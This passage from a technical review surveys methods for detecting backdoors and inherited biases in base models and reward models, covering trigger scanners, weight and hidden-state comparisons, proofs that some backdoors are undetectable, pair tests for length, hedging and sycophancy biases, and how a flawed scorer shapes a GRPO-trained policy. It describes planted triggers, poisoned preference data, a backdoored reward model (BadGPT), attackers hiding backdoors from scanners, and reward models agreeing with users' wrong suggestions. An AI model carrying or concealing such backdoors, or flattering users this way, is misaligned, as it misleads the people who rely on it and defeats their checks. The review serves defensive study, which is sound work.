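These results cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same planted response, and the six models in the code test shared a different trigger. Half of the training examples in the main test were poisoned, which gave the models plenty of poisoned text to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the poisoned share was only 0.1%.

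Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the first two steps, but the researchers used different weights for the two tasks in the third step and different tests in the fourth. For the fixed response, they checked whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions became alike, and for insecure code, they used a separate program to count security flaws. Detecting a backdoor that made a model prefer bad answers would require another test.

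In its announcement of the research, Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other types. Microsoft hasn't tried the scanner on models that process images and recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The method needs the trusted model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, and at least five clean fine-tunes of the same model for calibration. It subtracts the trusted weights from the suspect's and asks which token the change acts on most strongly:

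$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x(k) \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, and x(k) is the trusted model's internal representation of token k. A large σ(k) means fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. On its own, σ is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever data it uses. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the σ values for two unrelated clean fine-tunes.

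The calibration models solve this by showing what σ is normal for each token. Their average for token k is μ(k), and the usual spread is s(k). Suppose one token has a σ of 9.0, with a μ of 8.8 and an s of 0.5. Its z is (9.0 − 8.8) / 0.5 = 0.4. Another token has a σ of 3.0, with a μ of 1.0 and an s of 0.2, so its z is (3.0 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 10. The second token is much more suspicious, even though its σ is smaller.

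Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14. One of the vocabularies had 49,152 tokens, so chance can't explain this result.

However, the models are far smaller than a typical base model, and all learned the same simple task of answering questions about capital cities. Weight analysis may also get harder with scale. Khilar cites earlier work that scored adapters by their weights to distinguish poisoned ones from clean ones. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. At 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

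A method like this suits the customer-support team's adapter, since the base model can serve as the reference. It is less useful for the base model itself. The maker may have published an earlier version with only pretraining, but comparing the two would reveal only what the later training added. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would be in both versions, so it would largely cancel out.

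### Comparing outputs with a reference model

A checker who can run both the suspect model and the base it was fine-tuned from can compare their predictions. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this on ordinary web text. At each position, it lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in a text about something else. Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma in a similar way, but Diff Mining doesn't require the checker to guess what the fine-tuning was about.

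On models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of those biases. The two models must share a tokenizer, as an adapter and its base normally do.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a model from early 2026, and tested several comparison methods on them. They measured how high each method ranked a word that named the planted behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brought up whales when triggered. On the basic versions of these backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method.

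The best method over all 12 test cases used the model's weights. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output and translates them into words. In 11 cases, a relevant word was among the first ten. This result isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have to notice a word such as "whale" in a long list of tokens and realise that it mattered.

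Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two results that had looked like detections were not. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but most of those changes are harmless. The adapter in the example should make the model talk more about answer quality, because the stranger trained it to do that.

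Both Petrowitsch and colleagues and Khilar found that attackers who know how a scanning method works can often hide a backdoor from it.

Some planted preferences are too faint to notice in a model's ordinary answers. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) exaggerate such a preference until it is noticeable. They gave one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a hidden preference for owls and another copy one for the soft drink Fanta. Each copy showed its preference when the subject came up, but almost never otherwise.

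The researchers then attached a small add-on to the clean base model and trained it to imitate the suspect's word probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on had about 4 million parameters, too few to copy every difference between the models. According to the researchers, it therefore learned the most consistent difference, the preference, but not the many small ones that had masked it. Finally, two automated auditing agents questioned the suspect and the imitation 30 times each. The table shows how often they identified the preference.

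| Preference and auditing agent | Suspect model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls, AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta, AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |

Petri did worse with LoRA, a larger add-on, identifying the owl preference in only 10% of sessions. The main results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers told Petri to look for preferences and planted those preferences in a way that resembles how the add-on works. Still, a bias towards one company's products is the kind of fault that could pass from a base model into a scorer, and few other methods are designed to find it.

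### Comparing hidden states

The methods above compare weights or outputs. Haselhorst and colleagues compare the hidden states in between. They start with a clean model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it until its hidden states match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models new prompts and add up the remaining differences over all layers:

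$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here h is the hidden state at layer ℓ for prompt x, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. A high s(x) means that the suspect processes the prompt differently from the anchor.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts for eight backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters. The resulting rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85 for placing groups related to the backdoor near the top, where 1 is perfect and a random order scored 0.16 to 0.31. The checker doesn't need the exact trigger, because prompts on similar subjects also score highly. One model's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and a group of plain questions about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518.

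The ranking helps only if the trigger has a meaning. A random string of characters has no related subjects, so the ranking won't help find it unless the string itself happens to be among the prompts. The researchers also wrote a few groups to be close to the triggers, which someone who didn't know the triggers couldn't do. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, so a person has to decide whether that group looks suspicious.

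Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for individual features in the difference between two models' hidden states. The test used 2,500 inputs, 500 of which had the trigger, and counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, which is 125. A feature could therefore catch at most 25% of the triggered inputs. The best feature reached that maximum with perfect precision, meaning that it responded only to triggered inputs. But the result came from a model with 360 million parameters, and identifying the feature required triggered inputs, which a team scanning a downloaded model wouldn't have.

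### Searching for a feared behaviour

Someone checking a model often has no reference model to compare it with but knows what behavior to worry about, such as the model dropping its safeguards. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. It contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The simplest search worked best. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

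These figures overstate what a real checker could achieve, because the researchers had put the planted trigger in the pool of candidates. A checker could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three other search methods don't need a pool because they use the model's gradients to construct a string, but they never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

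The benchmark includes something close to a backdoored judge, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe and has a trigger that makes it label harmful ones safe. In three of the models, the trigger worked on 83% to 100% of harmful messages and stood out from the other candidates, while the clean versions had no such outlier. In Qwen3-4B, however, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor.

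Hughes and colleagues separated some triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input interacts with the weights behind a behaviour such as refusing. Planted triggers usually reduced this interaction by at least 20%, whereas most jailbreak strings did not. A filter based on this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all of the real triggers, but it can only sort candidates that the checker already has.

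*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the 2026 ICML version of this research, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and a search was likely to find jailbreaks instead. A reliable flag would be enough for a team that only has to accept or reject a model, but without the trigger, the team is unlikely to be able to tell a correct flag from a false one.

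### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not be able to solve the problem completely. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors so that no efficient test can tell the poisoned model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. Formally, for any test D that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\,P(D \text{ flags a backdoored model}) - P(D \text{ flags a clean model})\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

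where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. A test that catches nearly all of these models must therefore also flag nearly all clean ones.

Khilar summarises the main results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the theorem for two kinds of two-layer network by showing that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to larger image models, including vision transformers, which many image-based reward models use as encoders. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for another class of networks, in which even unlimited computing power doesn't help the checker. The same limits apply to finding the trigger, because anyone who found it could confirm that the model was poisoned.

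In all of these proofs, the attacker sets the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who can only supply poisoned data is in a weaker position. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, so this attacker can't plant a trigger that is too complex to learn. Kaneko also argues that someone with access to the weights can reconstruct any trigger the model can learn.

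If that is right, a scan is more likely to catch a backdoor planted by a data supplier than one planted by the model's maker, who controls every weight. The proofs rule out a general scanner that would catch every possible backdoor, but they don't cover today's large language models, and they aren't evidence that any maker has planted a backdoor.

### What a clean scan is worth

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 13 tries is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

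$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

So, at 95% confidence, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. To lower this limit to 1%, the researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Because most models are presumably clean, the probability that a flagged model is poisoned depends largely on the false alarm rate. Suppose that 1% of models are poisoned and that the scanner catches 88% of them, as it did in the main test. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be poisoned, and the scanner would flag 88 of those and miss 12.

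| False alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | Chance that a passed model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 99 | 47% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% | 0.13% |
| 21% | 2,079 | 4% | 0.15% |

The probability that a flagged model is poisoned could therefore be almost anywhere from 4% to 100%. Nobody knows how common poisoned models are, and if the share is much lower than 1%, the probability could be lower still. If one model in 10,000 is poisoned and the false alarm rate is 1%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

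When this scanner flags a model, it reports the suspicious string, so a team can check the result by prepending the string to new prompts and seeing what happens. The team should also try the string on a few unrelated models. If they react the same way, the string is probably a jailbreak or an ordinary instruction.

In the table, a clean result reduces the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 100 to between 1 in 650 and 1 in 830. These figures assume that the scanner catches 88% of all backdoors, but that rate comes from tests on a single trigger and response. If the scanner couldn't detect the backdoors in half of poisoned models and caught 88% of the rest, it would miss 56 of every 100. Even with no false alarms, a model that passed would then have a 0.56% chance of being poisoned, compared with 1% before the scan.

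Some evidence suggests that detection rates don't carry over well to new cases. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that detectors that had been accurate on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when the backdoor was planted with more or less intensive training than the benchmarks usually use.

### What changes when the model will become a reward model

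Several of these methods use the model's word predictions, so the team has to run them before replacing the last layer with a scoring layer.

| Method | What it needs from the suspect | Can it scan a finished reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Generated text | No |
| Kocher and colleagues | Scores for the next token | No |
| Talaei and colleagues | Probabilities for the next token | No |
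| Hughes and colleagues, token search | A behaviour to measure | Possibly, by measuring changes in the reward |
| Khilar | Weights | Possibly, with clean reward models for calibration |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Hidden states | Possibly, with a clean reward model as the anchor |

The entries marked "possibly" are inferences, since the researchers tested language models. A judge keeps its word-predicting layer, so all the methods can still be used on it. The frozen vision encoder in an image-based reward model never generated text, so only the methods that use weights or hidden states can be used on it.

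The team should scan the exact version of the base model that it will train. If it compresses the model or merges an adapter into it, it should scan again afterwards, because either step can activate a dormant backdoor. Backdoors that activate during the team's own training are harder to scan for, because the model no longer has its word-predicting layer by then. The team could train a copy of the base model on the same preference pairs with direct preference optimisation, which keeps that layer, and scan the copy. This might not activate the same backdoor, because the two kinds of training change the weights differently.

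A team that has downloaded a finished reward model can scan the base model named in its documentation. This could reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, but not one that the reward model's developer added. The team could also try putting the base model's original last layer back on the reward model and scanning the result. But reward training will have changed the hidden states that this layer uses, so a scan that finds nothing would be only weak evidence that the reward model has no backdoor.

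The published tests mostly looked for hostile, insecure or otherwise unwanted text, but the main danger in a reward model is that it will prefer the wrong response. The team could adapt the scanner's fourth step to test for this. Before removing the last layer, they could ask the base model to choose between good and bad answers to customers' questions, then check whether any of the scanner's candidate strings reverses its choices.

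A scan of the weights doesn't cover the files that come with them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a hidden rule in a configuration file can make an unaltered model behave like a backdoored one. In a reward model, the obvious place for such a rule is the chat template.

In the customer-support example, the team would scan the base model alone and then with the stranger's adapter merged into it. If a suspicious string has an effect only in the merged model, the adapter is the likely source, and the team can discard the adapter and keep the base. If the string has an effect in both, the problem is in the base model, and changing the adapter won't fix it.

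## Testing the finished reward model for inherited preferences

Suppose the customer-support team built its reward model on a base that leaned towards "loyalty" in the one-word comparison. To find out whether the reward model favours replies that talk customers out of cancelling, the team can take a reply that explains how to cancel, add a line urging the customer to stay, and see whether the score goes up.

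### Changing one feature at a time

This is a counterfactual pair test, and it has four steps:

1. Pick one feature of a response and write down how a good reward model should treat it.
2. Collect several hundred realistic prompts and prepare two responses to each, identical except for that feature.
3. Score both responses.
4. Count how often the version with the feature scores higher, and average the difference in scores.

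The standard in step 1 depends on the feature. If the feature has nothing to do with quality, each version should win about half the time. Hedging does affect quality, so "I'm not sure, but" should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

Comparing the average scores of two groups of existing responses is quicker but misleading, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison measures the typos too. Having a language model rewrite each response avoids this problem, but the rewriter also makes changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

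Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Let y′ be the response after the rewriter has removed the feature, and y″ be y′ after the rewriter has put it back. The estimate is

$$\text{effect of the feature} = r(x, y'') - r(x, y')$$

Suppose a reply that urges the customer to stay contains a typo and scores 2.0. The rewriter removes the urging and fixes the typo, and the score rises to 2.3. When the rewriter puts the urging back and leaves the typo fixed, the reply scores 2.7. Urging therefore adds 0.4 points, the difference between the two rewrites. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that urging lowers the score by 0.3, because fixing the typo also changed the score.

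This works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions, and if those changes add to the score independently of the feature. Length could easily violate the first condition, since adding a plea makes a reply longer and removing one makes it shorter. The team should check the lengths of its pairs before trusting the result.

Artificial pairs can reverse a finding. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English. When they used rules to convert RewardBench texts into the dialect, accuracy fell by four points on average, with a significant drop for 12 models, and all 17 scored the converted responses lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the African American Language version significantly higher and only six scored it significantly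 lower. Readers in earlier research rated text converted by similar rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been reacting partly to odd phrasing. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test because they had no prompts.

### How many pairs to test

Suppose the team wants to detect a reward model that scores the version with the feature higher 55% of the time instead of 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of catching a real preference of that size. The standard formula gives

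$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} = 784$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the two-sided 5% test, 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. Detecting a 60% preference would take 196 pairs, and detecting a 51% preference would take 19,600. Each pair should come from a different prompt, because ten variations on one question provide little more information than one. A team that tests 20 harmless features should expect one false alarm on average. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 prevents most false alarms but raises the requirement for detecting a 55% preference to about 1,500 pairs per feature.

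A win rate doesn't measure how much a feature matters, because a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, therefore used two measures. They built a reward model on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on legal advice from Reddit. When they put "I am a woman." in front of an answer, the model preferred that version to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. They then took pairs of different answers and put the phrase in front of the worse one. Accuracy fell from 79% to about 61%, so even this highly consistent preference didn't change most of the correct rankings.

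### Training a twin on another base

A pair test can reveal a preference but not where it came from. To find the source, the team can train a second reward model with the same preference data and settings but a different base model, then run the same pairs through both. Christian and colleagues used this design to show that differences over agency and communion came from the base model. They have published their trained models, so a team can practise the comparison on those.

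The team should also train its original model again with a new random seed to measure how much results vary by chance. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes, each as the share of pairs in which the reply urging the customer to stay scores higher.

| Original | Same base, new seed | Twin on another base | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 62% | 51% | The original base |
| 64% | 62% | 65% | The preference data, or a leaning that both bases share |
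| 64% | 52% | 57% | Unclear, because the seed alone changes the result this much |

When the twins agree, the team can test the base models themselves. Kumar and colleagues did this with six bases by asking each which of two answers was better. Before preference training, the bases had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred answers that began "I am white." to ones that began "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, all the reward models had similar preferences, favouring "I am a woman." and "I am black." over the alternatives. On a different dataset of machine-written responses, they generally gave the highest scores to answers with no such phrase.

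So in this case the reward model's training data overrode the base model's preferences, whereas the preferences that Christian and colleagues studied survived training. This may be because people on Reddit often mention who they are, so the data contained the relevant contrasts. If so, the team can't assume that one preference has the same source as the others.

The base and the data can also be jointly responsible, with the data supplying shortcuts and the base affecting which ones the model uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. For example, the word "never" is associated with contradictions in the training data. They edited such patterns out of the text without changing its meaning and checked whether the prediction changed. Of ten patterns, a classifier built on BERT relied on nine and a classifier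 built on RoBERTa relied on six, although both had learned from the same data.

Comparing the same reward model before and after a round of training isolates the effect of the data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for an older model and 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled the responses for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended. The estimate for eloquence, which the training was not meant to reward, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The earlier version had already learned from other preference data, so its preference for eloquence may not have come from the base model.

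### Five reward models compared

*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of recent reward models. Three of its five models came from Skywork's training pipeline but had different bases: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth was the Allen Institute's model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

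For the length test, they gave each model school mathematics problems with a wrong answer and a right one. The right answer averaged 171 words in its short form and 477 when padded. For the hedging test, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the right answer. To test for sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, using only questions the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion. They also tested the effect of adding a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to a right answer. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the label that scored highest and whether the model had ranked that question correctly.

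| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is long | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 7.5 points | 27.1 points | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13.9 points | 23.1 points | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 11.8 points | 30.6 points | 43% | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 25.0 points | 22.6 points | 58% | 0.27 |
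| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | Gained 34.2 points | 9.4 points | 63% | 0.00 |

All five reward models were biased on every test, but not always in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but chose it 84% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models penalised length instead. Their developers had tried to remove the familiar preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

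The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters differ mainly in their base. Changing that base from Llama to Qwen reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 7 points. Keeping Llama but changing from Skywork's training to the Allen Institute's raised it by 27 points. For length, the corresponding differences were about 6 and 18 points. The developer's data and methods therefore seem to matter more than the base for these two biases. The confidence correlation looks more like something inherited from the base, since both Llama-based models scored higher than both Qwen-based ones, but this is tentative because there was only one copy of each model and no repeated seeds. The penalty for hedging appears in every model, so the comparison can't show where it came from.

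Testing only on mathematics can make a reward model's sensitivity to answer order look like an effect of its Llama base. The researchers listed the answer options in a sentence and moved the right one from first place to last. On school mathematics, this changed the accuracy of the two Llama-based models by 18 and 24 points, and that of the Qwen-based ones by only 4 and 8. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, however, the order made no difference to Skywork's Llama-based model and changed the accuracy of the small Qwen-based one by 21 points.

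Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they measured how typical each was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. Skywork's Qwen-based reward models showed little preference for text typical of their own bases, with correlations of 0.06 for the larger model and −0.05 for the smaller, which is evidence against an inherited preference for the base's style. All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This preference is more likely to come from the preference data than from the base, because common preference datasets contain a lot of text from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

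### Correcting a bias inside the model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. Their method works on the hidden state h that feeds the scoring layer. For length, they average the hidden states of long right answers and of short ones, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction p. They then subtract the part of every hidden state that lies along it:

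$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength α is normally 1. The score is w · h, where w is the scoring layer's weights, so when α = 1, differences along p don't affect the score. The average score gap between the long and short examples used to find p is then guaranteed to be zero, so testing whether the correction works requires new examples.

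On new examples, accuracy with long right answers rose from 56% to 76% for the Allen Institute model and from 71% to 81% for Skywork's larger Qwen-based model. Skywork's Llama-based model improved by only 2 points. Correcting for hedging worked better, leaving a gap of less than 2 points in all four newer models. Each correction needed roughly 500 to 1,200 examples.

Combining the corrections reduced general accuracy slightly, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. The score of Skywork's larger Qwen-based model did not drop, while the Allen Institute's model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The researchers describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

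Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of the scores. In one Skywork model, correcting for hedging shrank the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. Because the policy's formula divides the score by β, a reduction this large has about the same effect as making the penalty for drifting four times as strong. A team that uses the correction should adjust β to match.

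This treatment did not work for sycophancy. When the researchers applied it to the Allen Institute's model on school mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. On questions the model had got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. Agreeing with a user is often right, and the model seems to represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way, so removing one direction can't target only the harmful kind.

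### Automating the search for biases

All these tests begin with a feature that someone thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model, the explainer, to suggest features. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses, then proposes features that might explain why the reward model scored one response higher. A second language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers used passing and failing proposals as preference data to train the explainer further.

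Requiring both changes is a useful safeguard. A rewriter that polishes every text it edits will tend to raise both scores, so a false proposal may pass the first check but should fail the second.

In tests on three reward models, 41% to 48% of the best explainers' proposals passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so a team should treat the proposals as hypotheses and run a full pair test on any that matter. The researchers identified six suspicious preferences from just 50 response pairs scored by a reward model built on Mistral. Two of them were for responses that repeated the user's details and responses that attached a precise confidence figure to an estimate. Few testers would have thought to check for the preference for confidence figures, especially after reading that reward models penalise hedging.

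The researchers then retrained this reward model on pairs in which the worse response showed one of the six habits. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining it instead on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the habits.

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar search for biases in judges. It tests suspected biases on questions with objectively correct answers, so a difference in taste can't explain a rise in the error rate.

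An explainer can find a preference but not its source. Running the explainer's proposals on a twin reward model would help identify the source, but He and colleagues didn't try this.

### Whose opinions the scores match

Many inherited preferences concern questions with no correct answer, so they can only be judged against what people think. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and had seven reward models score every option. Once converted to percentages, the scores for each question can be compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

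Some groups consistently matched the models better than others. The rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67 between models, and 0.91 when Elle compared only income groups. The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly changed its scores, so a team probably can't fix a poor match with a prompt.

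The conversion to percentages depends on the scale of the scores, so if a reward model's scores are all close together, its percentages will look like evenly divided opinion. Comparisons between groups within one model are therefore safer than comparisons between models. The seven models also date from about 2023, and because they differ in both base and data, Elle's study can't show which of the two produced the shared pattern.

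### Why a high benchmark score doesn't settle the matter

When Fein and colleagues ran their tests, Skywork's Llama-based model was at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, yet it accepted almost a third of users' wrong suggestions. Their corrections are even stronger evidence that the benchmark is a poor test for these biases. In Skywork's larger Qwen-based model, correcting for hedging cut the penalty from 23 points to 2, while the RewardBench 2 score went from 85.4% to 86.0%. In the Allen Institute's model, correcting for length raised accuracy on long answers by 19 points, but the benchmark score fell by 2. If removing most of a bias barely changes the score, we can't conclude from a good score that the bias is absent.

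A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still have inherited preferences, partly because most benchmark pairs don't test for any given bias. Accuracy also measures only which response scored higher, not by how much. Two reward models can rank every pair identically, one with gaps of 0.1 and the other with gaps of 3, and train very different policies. Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava found surface patterns in RewardBench 2 that are associated with the preferred response, although they didn't test whether reward models exploit them.

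In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who tries to remove one bias from a reward model. The attempt may succeed, shift the problem to a related bias, or overcorrect and make the results worse. They prove that all three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in it. A larger benchmark wouldn't solve this, because the difference may appear only in responses that a policy writes after training against the altered reward model. Of the 30 published bias-reduction studies they reviewed, none reported enough evidence to confirm success.

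### Flaws these tests can and cannot find

Pair tests are good at finding preferences that are always active, planted or not, provided that a person or an explainer suggests the right feature to test. For example, pairs of replies that differ only in the product they recommend would expose a preference for a supplier's own products.

A backdoor with a rare trigger is another matter. Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 prompts and the team scores responses to 10,000 random prompts. The chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger is

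$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts, and the team would then have to notice a few strange scores among them. If the trigger is a random string that customers never type, no amount of ordinary testing will find it.

Pair tests become useful again once a trigger scanner has produced a list of suspicious strings. The team can add each string to several hundred prompts or responses and compare how much the scores change in the reward model and in its twin, which has a different base. A large change in only one model would suggest that the cause is in that model's base. If both models' scores change, the string may affect reward models in general, or both bases may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

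The tests also cover only the kinds of response that someone has written. A reward model may score ordinary support replies fairly but give a very high score to an odd reply that no tester would think of, such as one that apologises in every sentence. A policy in training writes thousands of responses per step, so it may find that reply before the team does.

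## How a flawed scorer changes the model trained on it

A flaw in a scorer changes the policy only if three conditions hold during training. The flaw must affect the scores of responses that the policy writes. The policy must write some responses that benefit from the flaw and some that don't, because training works by comparing their scores. The difference in scores must also push the policy in the same direction often enough to add up.

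Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, shows how this works. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often eight, and the scorer gives each one a score r. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the policy in the customer-support example writes eight equally good replies. Seven score 2.0, and the eighth, which urges the customer to stay, scores 2.1. Its advantage is about 2.6, and would be the same if it had scored 12.0, because dividing by the spread of the scores removes their scale. When responses are equally good, a tiny bias in the scorer therefore changes the policy as much as a large one would.

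If the quality of the replies varied by about a point, the same 0.1 would add only about 0.1 to the advantage. That would hardly matter in one group, but it could accumulate over thousands of groups.

### Backdoored reward models and poisoned feedback

The first experiments on language models date from 2023. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who supplies a backdoored reward model to someone else. The attacker poisoned a tenth of the preference data for the reward model, a small DistilBERT. The policy, GPT-2, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor worked on 97.23% of triggered inputs in the reward model and on 98.37% in the policy trained on it. On ordinary reviews, the policy was 92.64% accurate, compared with 93.76% for one trained on a clean reward model.

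The conditions favoured the attacker. The trigger was already in the prompts, and the policy had only two possible answers, so it was bound to try the one the backdoor rewarded.

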